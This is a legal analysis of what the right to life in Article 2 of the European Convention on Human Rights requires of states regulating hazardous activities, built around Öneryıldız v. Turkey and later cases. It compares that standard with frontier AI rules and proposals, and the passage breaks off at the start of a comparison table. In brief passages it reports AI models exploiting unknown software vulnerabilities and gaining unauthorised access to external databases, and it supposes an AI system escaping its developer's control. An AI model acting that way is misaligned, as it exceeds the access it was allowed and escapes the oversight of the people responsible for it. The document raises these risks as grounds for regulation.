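# What a regulatory framework for hazardous activities must contain under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and how frontier AI rules compare

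## What does the right to life require of a state that allows a hazardous activity?

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a 1950 treaty in which most European states undertake to secure a list of rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) applies it. Anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation can bring a case there after trying the national courts, but only against a state, not a company. France, Turkey and the United Kingdom are Convention states, but the United States is not.

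Most of Article 2 of the Convention, which protects the right to life, forbids intentional killing and lists the few situations in which using lethal force is not a breach. Its opening sentence is broader: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The Court derives from this sentence a positive obligation, which is a duty on the state to act to protect a right, in addition to its duty not to violate that right itself. The Court reasons that because the Convention exists to protect human beings, its safeguards must be "practical and effective". Article 2 would hardly meet that standard if it only banned killing and let the state stand by while a badly run factory poisoned people living nearby.

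The legal scholar Dimitris Xenos argues in *Asserting the Right to Life (Article 2, ECHR)* (2007) that the state's responsibility follows from its power to regulate every activity within its jurisdiction, supervise it and enforce the rules. If the state does not use this power, it signals that it tolerates the harm. It may therefore have to answer for a death that a private company caused, because the Court examines how the state used its own powers.

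The leading judgment on hazardous activities, meaning activities that by their nature can endanger life, is *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*. The Grand Chamber, the largest formation of the European Court of Human Rights, delivered it on 30 November 2004. The case concerned household waste. The Court is not known to have applied the same rules to developers of AI models, so applying them there means arguing by analogy.

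### The explosion at Ümraniye

From 1972, under the authority of the city council, four districts of Istanbul dumped their household waste on a slope above a valley in Ümraniye. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away. Over the years people built houses without permission, closer and closer to the waste, and Maşallah Öneryıldız built one there in 1988. The authorities let the residents stay, taxed them and supplied them with public services.

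In April 1991 the district council asked a court to appoint experts. Their report of 7 May 1991 found that the tip did not meet the technical requirements of the waste regulations. Rotting refuse gives off methane, which is explosive when it makes up 5 to 15 per cent of the air, and the tip had no system for collecting or burning the gas. The experts warned of an explosion, and there were dwellings fifty metres away. Three of the councils concerned asked to have the report set aside but did not pursue the request. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to make the tip comply with the regulations. The city council resisted, and in 1992 it opposed the mayor of Ümraniye when he asked for a court order to close the site. The council was planning modern replacements, due in 1993.

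The district council had given notice that dumping would end on 15 May 1993, but the methane exploded on 28 April. A landslide of refuse engulfed about ten homes and 39 people died, including nine relatives of Mr Öneryıldız.

The Court held that the Article 2 duty to protect life covers any activity, public or not, in which life may be at stake, and that it applies all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It rejected Turkey's argument that Article 2 did not cover accidents of this kind. Turkey had warned that, if it did, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might amount to a violation. How harmful the activity was, how the victim came to be exposed and whether anyone acted deliberately help to decide whether the state is responsible, but they do not affect whether Article 2 applies.

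Turkey had also tried to play down the risk of waste sites by comparing them with nuclear installations. Xenos reads the judgment as rejecting such comparisons, because whether an activity is dangerous depends on the activity itself. The Court did cite European texts that treat waste disposal as dangerous, but he thinks they only confirm that people knew of the danger, which scientific knowledge or earlier accidents can show equally well. If he is right, a state cannot escape Article 2 because no European standard exists yet for a new industry.

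The range of activities covered has since widened. The environmental case-law guide of the European Court of Human Rights (2025) lists reservoir management, the secret production of rocket fuel, a weapons-dismantling facility, and exposure to asbestos at a private metallurgical company. The Court's Registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges.

### The formula of paragraphs 89 and 90

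The Court stated its general rules in paragraphs 89 and 90 of the judgment. Under paragraph 89, the state's primary duty is to set up a framework of laws and administrative arrangements "designed to provide effective deterrence" against threats to life, so a statute that no authority applies is not enough. The French text, the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Öneryıldız c. Turquie*, requires the framework to aim at effective prevention as well as to deter. A state that waited for deaths and then punished the culprits would, at best, meet only the deterrence requirement.

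In paragraph 89, the Court draws on earlier non-industrial cases, including *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), which arose from criminal violence between individuals. In paragraph 90, it applies the duty to dangerous activities, with special emphasis on "regulations geared to the special features of the activity in question", above all the level of the potential risk to life. The Court did not put it this way, but it follows that a general law of negligence would not normally be enough on its own.

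The Court said that the regulations "must govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity". These five subjects cover an activity from before it begins until it ends. Turkish waste law in 1991 had some rules on each of them, and the table compares those rules with the condition of the tip. The Court did not itself group the facts under these five headings.

| Head | Turkish rule | The Ümraniye tip |
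|---|---|---|
| Licensing | City councils could issue permits for waste sites | In use since the early 1970s, in breach of technical standards from the start |
| Setting up | No tip within 1,000 metres of housing | Dwellings fifty metres from the refuse |
| Operation | Drains to collect the gas, then controlled release or use as fuel | No gas collection |
| Security | A fence around the site | No wall or fence towards the dwellings |
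| Supervision | Monitoring under the waste regulations | Experts put one-eighth of the liability on the environment ministry, for failing to monitor the tip effectively |

The rules in the middle column had little wrong with them. Turkey's failures were in complying with them, as the right-hand column shows, which is why the Court asks both whether the rules themselves deserve criticism and whether the authorities followed them. The Court's own findings were narrower than the table. It found that the tip had opened and operated without meeting the technical standards, and that no coherent system of supervision pushed those responsible to protect the public or made the various authorities work together. Its statements about opening, operation and supervision therefore rest on facts that it judged, but it said little about "security" beyond using the word.

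Paragraph 90 also requires the rules to "make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" that effectively protect people whom the activity endangers. The French text uses *toute personne concernée* (any person concerned), which describes a private operator as naturally as a city council. On any reading, a recommendation that an operator may ignore does not meet this requirement.

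The Court singled out the public's right to information among the preventive measures. Turkey could not show that anyone had given the residents of Ümraniye the means to assess the risk they faced. But the Court added that a warning would not have cleared the state without more practical steps against the danger. The regulations must also provide procedures, suited to the activity's technical aspects, for finding faults in the processes and mistakes by those in charge at every level.

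### Framework, operational and procedural duties

Paragraphs 89 and 90 describe the framework duty, which requires the state to have, apply and enforce laws and administrative arrangements that protect life from the activity. The duty applies even if nobody has pointed out a particular danger. Turkey breached it by letting the tip operate for some twenty years even though it did not meet the technical standards.

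Once the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to life, they have an operational duty to take specific preventive steps. In the Ümraniye case, the Court found that various authorities knew of the risk by 27 May 1991 at the latest, when they received the experts' report, and that the departments in charge of the tip must have known about the methane in any case. The authorities failed to install a gas-extraction system in time, although Turkish regulations already required one.

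Turkey answered that there had been no immediate danger, that it was busy with a large new waste scheme and that it could not clear a whole settlement overnight. The Court replied that the risk had existed long before the report and could only grow while the tip went on operating as before. A danger can therefore be "immediate" even if it takes almost two more years to materialise. The Court accepted that states have a wide margin of appreciation on cost and policy, meaning room to choose how they meet a Convention duty, but it considered that gas extraction would have been effective without straining public resources excessively. Gas extraction was also the more humane course, and Turkey had itself argued against clearing the slum on humanitarian grounds.

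The procedural duty begins when people have died. The state must start an independent investigation of its own accord, one that can establish what happened, where the regulatory system failed and which officials or authorities were involved. In Istanbul the public prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry two days after the explosion, and the Court praised the investigators for acting promptly. It still found a separate violation, because the later trial of two mayors never dealt with the authorities' responsibility for the deaths.

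The judgment does not clearly separate the framework duty from the operational duty. The defective regulatory framework was a ground of the decision, because the Court named it first when it summed up why the state was responsible and held that the defects had played a part in the chain of events that led to the accident. But the Court began its assessment with the experts' warning, which it called "a decisive factor", and came to the defects of the framework only at the end. It could therefore be argued, with some force, that Turkey lost because it ignored a warning, and that the case is weaker authority on what the rules must contain where no warning has been given.

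Article 2 also applies where a person has survived a serious risk to life, according to the European Court of Human Rights' guide. If exposure to the hazard was not life-threatening, the Court may examine the case under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. It did so for workers who had breathed asbestos but had not developed a life-threatening condition.

### What "security" means

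The English word can mean safety, in the sense that a plant does not explode or leak, or protection against people who break in, steal or sabotage. The difference hardly matters for a rubbish tip, but it matters a good deal for an AI developer, whose models someone may try to steal.

The French text does not settle the point. Paragraph 90 has *la sécurité*, which in everyday French can mean either safety or security. Paragraph 98 suggests the meaning is closer to safety, since the European Court of Human Rights refers there to *mesures de sécurité sanitaires et techniques* where the English has "health and safety and technical requirements". But the French does not always use *sécurité* for "safety", as paragraph 97 has *réglementations de protection* where the English has "safety regulations". The Court did not define the term in either language when it set out the formula.

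Turkish law required a fence around a rubbish tip, and the experts listed the lack of one among the dangers to nearby residents. A fence keeps people away from a hazard whatever their reason for being there, but the experts were concerned about the residents' health and did not mention intruders.

"Security" therefore most probably means safety first of all. Only that meaning has direct support in the language of the judgment, but there is a fairly strong argument that the word also covers protection against intruders. Rules must fit the special features of an activity and its level of risk, so if interference by outsiders is one of the ways the activity can kill, the rules must cover it. The theft of explosives or poisons can count among the "inherent risks" in paragraph 90, even though the thief comes from outside, because the nature of the material makes the theft dangerous. The duty to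 have a deterrent framework also grew out of cases about violent crime, so the Court can hardly treat wrongdoing by third parties as outside that duty.

### Later judgments

The Court has gone on using the formula. For the sentence that runs from licensing to supervision, the guide of the European Court of Human Rights cites three judgments after *Öneryıldız*:

- *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), on mudslides that killed people in July 2000;
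- *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012), on a flood in August 2001 after the operators of a reservoir released water during heavy rain;
- *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), on asbestos at a workplace that a state-owned corporation ran.

*Budayeva* is the odd one, since no industry caused the mudslides.

The most important recent case is *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, of 30 January 2025. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2* page, a running list of selected cases, it concerned decades of illegal dumping of hazardous waste in Campania, often by organised criminal groups. The Court held that Article 2 applied even though the dumping took place outside any legal framework, and it did not require the residents to prove that a particular substance had caused a particular illness. The guide, in its version of 17 September 2025, cites this judgment for the primary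 duty to have a deterrent framework and for the public's right to information, but not for the five heads. The latest authority it gives for those is *Brincat*, although it still presents the whole formula as current law.

The Court has also applied the other two duties in recent cases. *Durdaj and Others v. Albania* (2023) dealt with the investigation and criminal proceedings after an explosion at the Gërdec weapon decommissioning facility. According to *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine*, a notice from Matrix Chambers, a London set of barristers, the Court found a violation on 2 July 2026 in the death of a ten-year-old boy struck by a train near Irpin station in 2016. Local residents had used an unofficial crossing there for many years, and the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures against a danger they knew about.

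## How does the Court decide whether a framework was good enough?

Ümraniye was an easy case in one respect: Turkey had suitable rules and did not follow them. It is harder to judge a state whose rules were thin, or whose officials had not yet understood the danger. The Court has no fixed test for such cases, but its judgments return to the same few questions. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, analyses them at length, and the following order draws on her work:

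1. Did the state have rules on the activity?
2. Did the rules fit the activity and its risks?
3. Did the authorities apply them?
4. What did the authorities know about the risk, or what ought they to have known?
5. Could reasonable measures have reduced the risk to the person who complains?

The Court rarely addresses the questions one by one. Stoyanova criticises it for not keeping knowledge, causation and reasonableness separate, so that a strong finding on one can make up for a weak finding on another, often without explanation.

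### The rules and their application

A state that restricts a right without a legal basis automatically breaches the Convention. The same test would not work for a failure to act, because no state has a legal provision for everything it does not do. Stoyanova warns that a state that tried to have one would end up regulating every part of people's lives.

A missing rule therefore does not by itself establish a violation. In *Lozovyye v. Russia* (2018), Russian law did not expressly oblige the authorities to tell relatives that someone had died as a result of a crime. The Court said that this gap was not enough for a violation of Article 8, but found one because the officials had not shown reasonable diligence in trying to inform the family. *Lozovyye* did not concern hazardous activities, for which *Öneryıldız* expressly requires regulations, so a gap in the rules on such an activity should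 weigh more heavily. The Court is flexible about the form of the rules, and has reviewed decrees and protocols as well as statutes.

The Court examines the content of the rules more closely in some cases than in others. In *Iliya Petrov v. Bulgaria* (2012), a boy suffered a severe electric shock after entering an unlocked transformer in a children's park. The Court asked specifically whether Bulgarian law provided for the marking of high-voltage equipment and for regular checks on it. In *Kolyadenko*, the Russian reservoir case, it asked only whether the authorities had assessed the risks and taken practical measures to ensure "effective protection". Stoyanova objects that words such as "effective" and "adequate" provide no standard for judging an omission unless the Court also explains how much protection they require.

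If the authorities broke the state's own law, the case against the state is stronger, partly because the law's existence helps to prove that the state knew about the danger. In *Brincat*, the Court accepted that Malta knew about the dangers of asbestos from 1987 at the latest, because it had adopted rules to protect workers from it by then.

The breach also makes it easier to link the state's failure to the harm. The Court assumes that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm, and does not require proof that obeying it would have prevented it. In *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the government denied that a gold mine was harmful. The Court did not need to resolve the scientific dispute, because the mine was operating in defiance of Turkish court decisions. It took a similar approach under Article 2 in *Kalender v. Turkey* (2009), which concerned a fatal accident at a railway station.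 The Court found a violation because of the number and seriousness of the breaches of national safety regulations.

Even so, a state that fails to apply one measure in its own law does not necessarily breach Article 2, because it may have protected life by other means. In *Kapa and Others v. Poland* (2021), on traffic noise, the Court treated noise above the statutory limits as relevant but not enough to establish a violation. A state that obeys its own law can still breach Article 2 if that law is too weak.

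### What the authorities knew or ought to have known

A state is liable under Article 2 only if it was at fault, not merely because an activity killed someone. The threshold for fault is not high. In *Osman*, the Court rejected the United Kingdom's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard of the duty to protect life should count. It is enough that the authorities ought to have known of the risk.

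For the framework duty, the authorities need not have known who was in danger, or that the danger was immediate. Stoyanova finds neither requirement in the case law: awareness of a general problem is enough, and the applicant is simply one of the people it has affected. The Court can infer knowledge readily, as it did in *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), where a boy had died in a water-filled pit at a private building site. Turkey argued that nobody could have foreseen the accident because the work had only just begun. The Court answered that it could assume the authorities knew about the site because they had issued a building permit.

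"Ought to have known" is less clear than it sounds. It could mean any of the following:

- The danger was scientifically foreseeable at the time, whether or not any official had read the science.
- The authorities would have recognised the danger if they had done their job, for example by making inspections or consulting studies.
- The authorities should have recognised the danger from the information they already had.

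The Court has never chosen between these readings. Stoyanova distinguishes them because they can lead to different results. Holding officials to the science of the day is demanding, and may be unfair where the science was inconclusive. Judging them only on the information they had is easier on the state, but could let it use its failure to investigate as an excuse. In *Brincat* the Court relied on objective scientific research. It also expects a state to keep monitoring an activity that is dangerous by nature, so a government that allows one gains little by failing to investigate its risks.

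AI regulation offers a fairly direct parallel. If a Convention state required frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report serious incidents, it would struggle to deny knowing what the reports contained. A state that required no reports could not safely rely on its ignorance either, at least if it accepted that the activity was hazardous.

Stoyanova argues that a test of what the state knew or ought to have known is based on prevention, which deals with known or knowable risks, rather than precaution, which calls for protection even while the science is uncertain. If so, the most speculative dangers of a new technology fall outside the framework duty until there is better evidence for them. The question is not entirely settled, because the European Court of Human Rights' environmental guide lists decisions that mention the precautionary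 principle.

The Court tries to avoid hindsight by asking what people knew when the state should have acted. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), divers who had worked for private companies in the North Sea blamed Norway for damage to their health. The companies had used decompression tables to plan divers' return to normal pressure, and some of the tables brought divers back too quickly. The Court thought that earlier action against those tables would probably have removed a major cause of risk, but it could say so only in hindsight. At the time, it was widely believed that diving had no serious long-term effects unless a diver got decompression sickness.

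The Court therefore based its finding of an Article 8 violation on the secrecy of the tables rather than on Norway's failure to ban them sooner. The authorities had knowingly let the companies keep the tables secret for competitive reasons, although the divers needed the information to judge the risk for themselves. This approach avoids hindsight, because a state can notice that workers lack information before anyone knows what the information will show. Stoyanova doubts this reasoning and asks why the divers would have behaved differently after reading the tables if experts did not yet understand the tables' effects.

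The applicant must normally prove that the state knew or ought to have known of the risk, but the Court is flexible when officials hold the evidence. It noted in *Öneryıldız* that after an industrial accident, the public authorities are often the only ones who know enough to work out what happened. In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), a case about pollution from a steel plant, it expected the state to justify the burden on nearby residents with "detailed and rigorous data".

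### The link between the defect and the harm

A poor framework does not in itself violate Article 2. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), which concerned a death after hospital treatment, the Grand Chamber held that the Court must assess alleged deficiencies concretely, not in the abstract. The applicant must show that they operated to the patient's detriment.

The claim in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998) failed at this point. The applicant attributed her leukaemia to her father's exposure to radiation from nuclear tests during his military service. She complained that the state had neither monitored his exposure nor warned her parents. The Court accepted that the state had a duty to protect life, but was unsure whether monitoring her health from birth would have led to an earlier diagnosis and a milder illness.

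Under the Court's usual test, the state is responsible if it failed to take reasonably available measures that "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The applicant does not have to prove that the harm would not have happened if the state had acted properly. The Court rejected that "but for" test in *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2002). In *Cevrioğlu*, it was enough that proper inspections would have made it more likely that someone would find and correct the faults at the building site, even though a private individual bore primary responsibility for the accident.

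The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) shows why a stricter test would often defeat the purpose. Experts for the Istanbul prosecutor assigned a quarter of the liability for the explosion to each of the city council, the district council and the slum inhabitants. They assigned an eighth each to the environment ministry and the government, whose amnesties had encouraged illegal building. No public body therefore had more than a quarter of the blame. The Court, however, holds the state responsible as a whole, and Turkey could not shift responsibility to residents whose settlement it had tolerated.

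The Court has described the link in many ways, calling the state's failure a "relevant factor" in one case and the "decisive factor" in another. In *Vilnes* it said only that disclosure "might conceivably have helped". Stoyanova doubts that these phrases mark real differences. She suggests that the weak link in *Vilnes* mattered less because making the companies disclose their tables would hardly have burdened Norway.

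*Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) went further. A student had carried out a school shooting with a licensed gun, which the police had not seized beforehand despite doubts about his fitness to have one. The Court accepted that the police could not have foreseen the attack and that their decision was not causally relevant to the killings. It still found a violation, because any misuse of firearms carries such a high risk to life. Stoyanova thinks this extends state responsibility questionably far. Supporters of strict AI regulation could cite *Kotilainen* to argue that a state can be held responsible for harm from a very dangerous activity with almost no proof of causation, but they would be unwise to rely on it heavily because it is so hard to reconcile with the rest of the case law.

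In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), by contrast, the Court found no violation after prisoners on leave or in semi-liberty murdered the applicant's son. He would not have died at their hands if Italy had kept them in prison, but nothing had alerted the authorities to a real and immediate danger from these men, and society benefits from reintegrating prisoners.

The Court also distinguishes isolated mistakes from failures of the system. If a state has made adequate provision for high professional standards in its hospitals, one doctor's error of judgement does not put it in breach. But a state can be in breach even if its legal framework is not grossly defective. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), on the covert filming of a girl by her stepfather, the Grand Chamber asked whether the law had given her an acceptable level of protection, and rejected the test of whether the legislation had "significant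 flaws". Stoyanova notes, however, that the Court has not used the acceptable level of protection standard since.

### The margin of appreciation

The last of the five questions is whether the measures in dispute were reasonable. Under *Öneryıldız*, the Court must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, who must set priorities with limited resources. The applicant usually has to identify a further measure the state could have taken, and the state must then explain why it did not take it. In *Budayeva*, the mudslide case, the applicants named a warning system and the upkeep of the mud-protection works. Russia's own policies already provided for both, which made it difficult to call them excessive.

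"Margin of appreciation" has two meanings in this context, and Stoyanova criticises the Court for using one term for both. The first is the state's freedom to choose among measures that protect people well enough. The second is the Court's deference to national authorities. As an international court, it may decline to examine their decisions closely because they are better placed to make them. A finding of no violation based on deference does not mean that the state chose the best measures, or even that the Court compared them with others, though people may take it as approval.

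The margin is narrower for man-made hazards. In *Budayeva*, the Court said that the concern about disproportionate burdens weighs more heavily in emergency relief after a meteorological event, which is beyond human control, than in the regulation of dangerous activities. This is mainly because a state can usually foresee the risks of an industrial activity better than those of a storm, and can control the activity by attaching conditions to it or stopping it. The Court has said that the duty to protect grows as a hazard becomes more predictable. Stoyanova regards control as central because the more of it a state has, the more closely its failures are linked to the harm and the more the Court expects of it.

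For natural hazards, by contrast, the duties apply in particular where the danger is imminent and clearly identifiable, especially if it keeps recurring where people live. The difference is one of degree, since the Court still found against Russia in *Budayeva*.

By analogy, frontier AI development belongs with the man-made hazards, because companies start it deliberately and a state can regulate or stop it within its jurisdiction. This suggests a narrow margin of appreciation, although the argument from predictability is weaker for AI. If neither the developer nor independent experts can say what a new model will be able to do, a government can fairly claim that it could not have foreseen every danger. It would find it much harder to defend not requiring tests for dangers that experts had already described.

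### A list from the Court: *KlimaSeniorinnen*

*Öneryıldız* lists the subjects that regulations must cover, from licensing to supervision, but leaves most of their content open. The Grand Chamber was much more specific in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (9 April 2024). Four individual women and an association of older Swiss women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The Court held that the four women did not qualify as victims, but it allowed the association to bring the case and decided it under Article 8.

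Knowledge was not in dispute for long. According to the extract in the guide of the European Court of Human Rights, the Court took it "as a matter of fact" that climate change seriously threatens human rights and that states know this and can act. It gave states a narrower margin on whether to commit themselves to the necessary aims, and a wide one on how to achieve them. It then said that it would examine whether the authorities had paid due regard to the need to:

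- adopt general measures with a target date for carbon neutrality and a remaining carbon budget up to that date, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions;
- set intermediate targets and pathways that can in principle achieve the national goals in time;
- provide evidence that they have met the targets or are in the process of meeting them;
- keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
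- act in good time, appropriately and consistently when drawing up and carrying out the legislation and measures.

The Court added procedural safeguards, including public access to information about the rules. Switzerland had not quantified its emission limits through a carbon budget or an equivalent, and it had missed earlier targets. The Court found a violation by sixteen votes to one.

The best argument for such a list is that a state can read it in advance. The list also addresses much of Stoyanova's criticism, made a year earlier, that words like "adequate" provide no standard for measuring an omission. It is especially useful where harm has so many sources that hardly any victim could trace an injury to one defect in one country's law. It is also less intrusive than it may look, because the Court required Switzerland to have a carbon budget, or something equivalent, but did not set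 the budget's size.

Critics, however, question whether judges should be writing policy requirements at all. In 1968, in a case about languages in Belgian schools, Judge Wold warned that weighing general interests against rights would take the Court into "the very middle of the internal political question" of each state. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, Judge Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had gone beyond what the Court may legitimately do. He feared that litigation over the new duties would distract governments from acting on climate change. Stoyanova worries more broadly that positive obligations can encourage states to become intrusive in order to avert every risk, although a society has to accept some.

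A further, practical objection is that judges usually know less about a technical field than its regulators, and that a list can become outdated. The duty to keep the targets up to date deals with part of this problem, but the Court may still have chosen the wrong instruments initially.

Whether a list is justified probably depends on where its content comes from. For climate change, the Court could draw on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, and on a large body of settled science with a common unit of measurement. Without comparable support, a list would rest mainly on the judges' own views. The Court's guide also puts the climate duties under a separate heading of "specific considerations", apart from the general rules on dangerous activities. It would therefore be a mistake to claim that the Court requires an AI equivalent of carbon budgets, such as limits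 on computing power. A more modest argument can be defended, that where a state has set itself aims for controlling a serious hazard, the Court may expect it to show that it is meeting them and to revise them when the evidence changes.

### What a gap in a framework can prove

The Court set out a list of criteria in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, but said it would make an overall assessment and that a shortcoming in one respect would not necessarily put a state outside its margin of appreciation. The same caution applies more strongly in Article 2 cases on hazardous activities, because they normally start from a particular death or a serious risk to a particular person's life. The Court examines the defects that contributed to that death or risk and may never consider the others.

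Comparing AI laws with the Court's formula can show that a law lacks, for example, any licensing requirement. Whether that gap would breach Article 2 depends on the facts of a case, and the comparison involves no actual death or victim. A licensing requirement might have had no prospect of preventing the accident, or the state might have protected people equally well through inspections and a power to stop a dangerous project. But if officials had known of a serious danger and had no legal means of keeping an unfit company from starting work, the lack of a licensing requirement could be central to the case.

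## Which rules and proposals for frontier AI can be measured, and why by this standard?

The formula from *Öneryıldız* applies to frontier AI only if developing the most capable models is a hazardous activity under Article 2, a question the Court is not known to have decided. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI. They focus on human extinction, the most extreme danger, which makes their argument ambitious but harder to defend than it needs to be.

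### From the right to life to a duty to regulate AI

Human rights treaties do not bind companies, so Druzin and colleagues rely on the state's positive obligation to protect life, which covers both private and public laboratories. The threat need not come from a human being, as the mudslides in *Budayeva* show, so in their view a state would also have to guard against an AI system that had escaped its developer's control.

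Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, so they rely on the precautionary principle, at least where the harm could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this principle, best known from environmental law, has become a general principle of international law and therefore shapes the right to life. If so, a state could breach that right by doing nothing about AI, even if nobody could quantify the risk.

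Druzin and colleagues draw much of their support from outside Strasbourg. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a worldwide treaty. In General Comment No. 36, its guidance on the right to life, the Committee asks states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats and says a state can be in breach even if nobody dies. It also endorses precaution for environmental damage and climate change. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar position in 2017. Druzin and colleagues also cite Strasbourg case law, including *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), on pollution from a gold mine, *Öneryıldız* and *Kolyadenko*. They then apply the Court's five heads of regulation to AI, but leave open what form the rules should take.

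These authorities support the argument only in part. Neither the Committee nor the Inter-American Court can bind the Strasbourg Court, and both were addressing environmental matters when they endorsed precaution. The Strasbourg Court decided *Tătar* under Article 8 rather than Article 2, and in *Öneryıldız* the experts' warning left no scientific doubt about the risk.

Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) to show that a threat need not be imminent, but the outcome weakens their argument. Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Human Rights Committee about rising seas that could make their islands uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period gave Australia time to protect the islanders.

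### The demand for a real and imminent risk

The "real and immediate risk" test from *Osman* applies to the operational duty, not the framework duty. Druzin and colleagues treat it as an obstacle that the precautionary principle must remove. But if experts have already described how AI could kill, for example by helping attackers shut down a hospital's computers, the framework duty is enough and the precautionary principle adds little.

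Imminence becomes a problem if someone complains before any harm has occurred. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Grand Chamber said that Article 2 applies to complaints about climate change only where there is a "real and imminent" risk to life, which it explained as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with some closeness in substance and time to the harm alleged by the applicant. It left open whether the association's case met this test.

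An applicant who asked the Court today to protect her from human extinction caused by a future AI system would probably fail. She would have no evidence comparable to the records of deaths in heatwaves, and she would struggle to qualify as a victim because she would be no more exposed than anyone else. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), in which people living near a nuclear power station could not show that they faced a specific and imminent danger. That case concerned access to a court, not the right to life, but it shows that the Court may reject a claim about a catastrophe it considers remote.

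A case brought after a death would be much stronger. The relatives would have to meet the Court's usual tests of knowledge and causation, but would not have to prove that the danger had been imminent. Some scientific uncertainty would not defeat their claim, just as it did not defeat the residents' claim in *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about illegal waste dumping.

### Disagreement among experts

Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is old for this field, and it measured researchers' opinions rather than the danger itself. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely, but say that its probability is unclear and that ignoring the risk would be imprudent.

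Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar McGinnis, who argues that regulation aimed at existential risk from AI should wait until regulators know more, because AI's benefits are certain while there is no consensus on the risk. They answer with the work of Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts precaution where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, provided that regulators choose the least costly means. This is a good answer to McGinnis, but Sunstein was writing about whether a policy is sensible, not whether a treaty requires it.

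For some dangers the evidence is now much firmer. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note that AI models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that "the risks are clearly here" and compared frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He has a commercial interest in the rules, but a government would find it hard to claim it did not know about a danger that a leading developer had described in public. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, still considers the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks uncertain.

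The analogy with *Öneryıldız* is therefore fairly strong for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and for other dangers where the mechanism is known and there is evidence that current models can contribute. It is weak for extinction, but many of the same rules would address both kinds of danger. A state can make developers test for dangerous capabilities without first deciding which catastrophe is most probable.

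### The Council of Europe's handbook and its AI treaty

The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation within which the Court operates, has published a handbook on human rights and AI. According to its chapter on states' duties, *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC* (the European Social Charter, a treaty on social rights), a state may be accountable when it fails to regulate private industry properly. The chapter cites *Hatton and Others v. the United kingdom* (2003), a case about night flights at Heathrow. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 8 in that case, so *Hatton* supports the principle but does not show how bad regulation must be for a state to breach the Convention.

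For AI, the handbook calls for mandatory human rights due diligence, effective regulation and oversight throughout a system's life, but it cites no judgment for this. It cites *Öneryıldız* on procedures for finding faults, and it suggests that the margin of appreciation could narrow significantly where AI poses serious risks to human rights. Its examples of failures to regulate are algorithmic bias and opaque decisions, which are very different from mass casualties. The handbook is guidance that does not bind the Court, but it shows that the Council of Europe already applies the case law on industrial hazards to AI companies.

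The Council of Europe has also adopted a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. The drafters thought detailed duties might be premature or obstruct innovation, and that more states would join a looser text. They decided to regulate private companies only indirectly, through the states. Stoyanova counts this decision among the ways the negotiations lowered the level of protection.

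Stoyanova does not think abstract obligations are necessarily weak. The treaty requires activities during the life of an AI system to be consistent with human rights, and its principles, which include oversight, reliability and risk management, could help the Court interpret the European Convention. The Court often uses other Council of Europe treaties in this way. However, the treaty has a serious gap for frontier AI because Article 3 excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's work on an unreleased model could therefore be excluded.

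The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, eleven member states, the EU, the United States and four other countries had signed it, but none had ratified it. Any later ratifications are unconfirmed, so it is unsafe to assume the treaty is binding law in December 2026.

### The laws, commitments and proposals

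Most of the rules for frontier developers cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵. Several of the rules also set a revenue threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall on large companies.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
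|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Companies that place such models on the EU market | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the European Commission can designate others | In force; these duties have applied since August 2025 | Yes |
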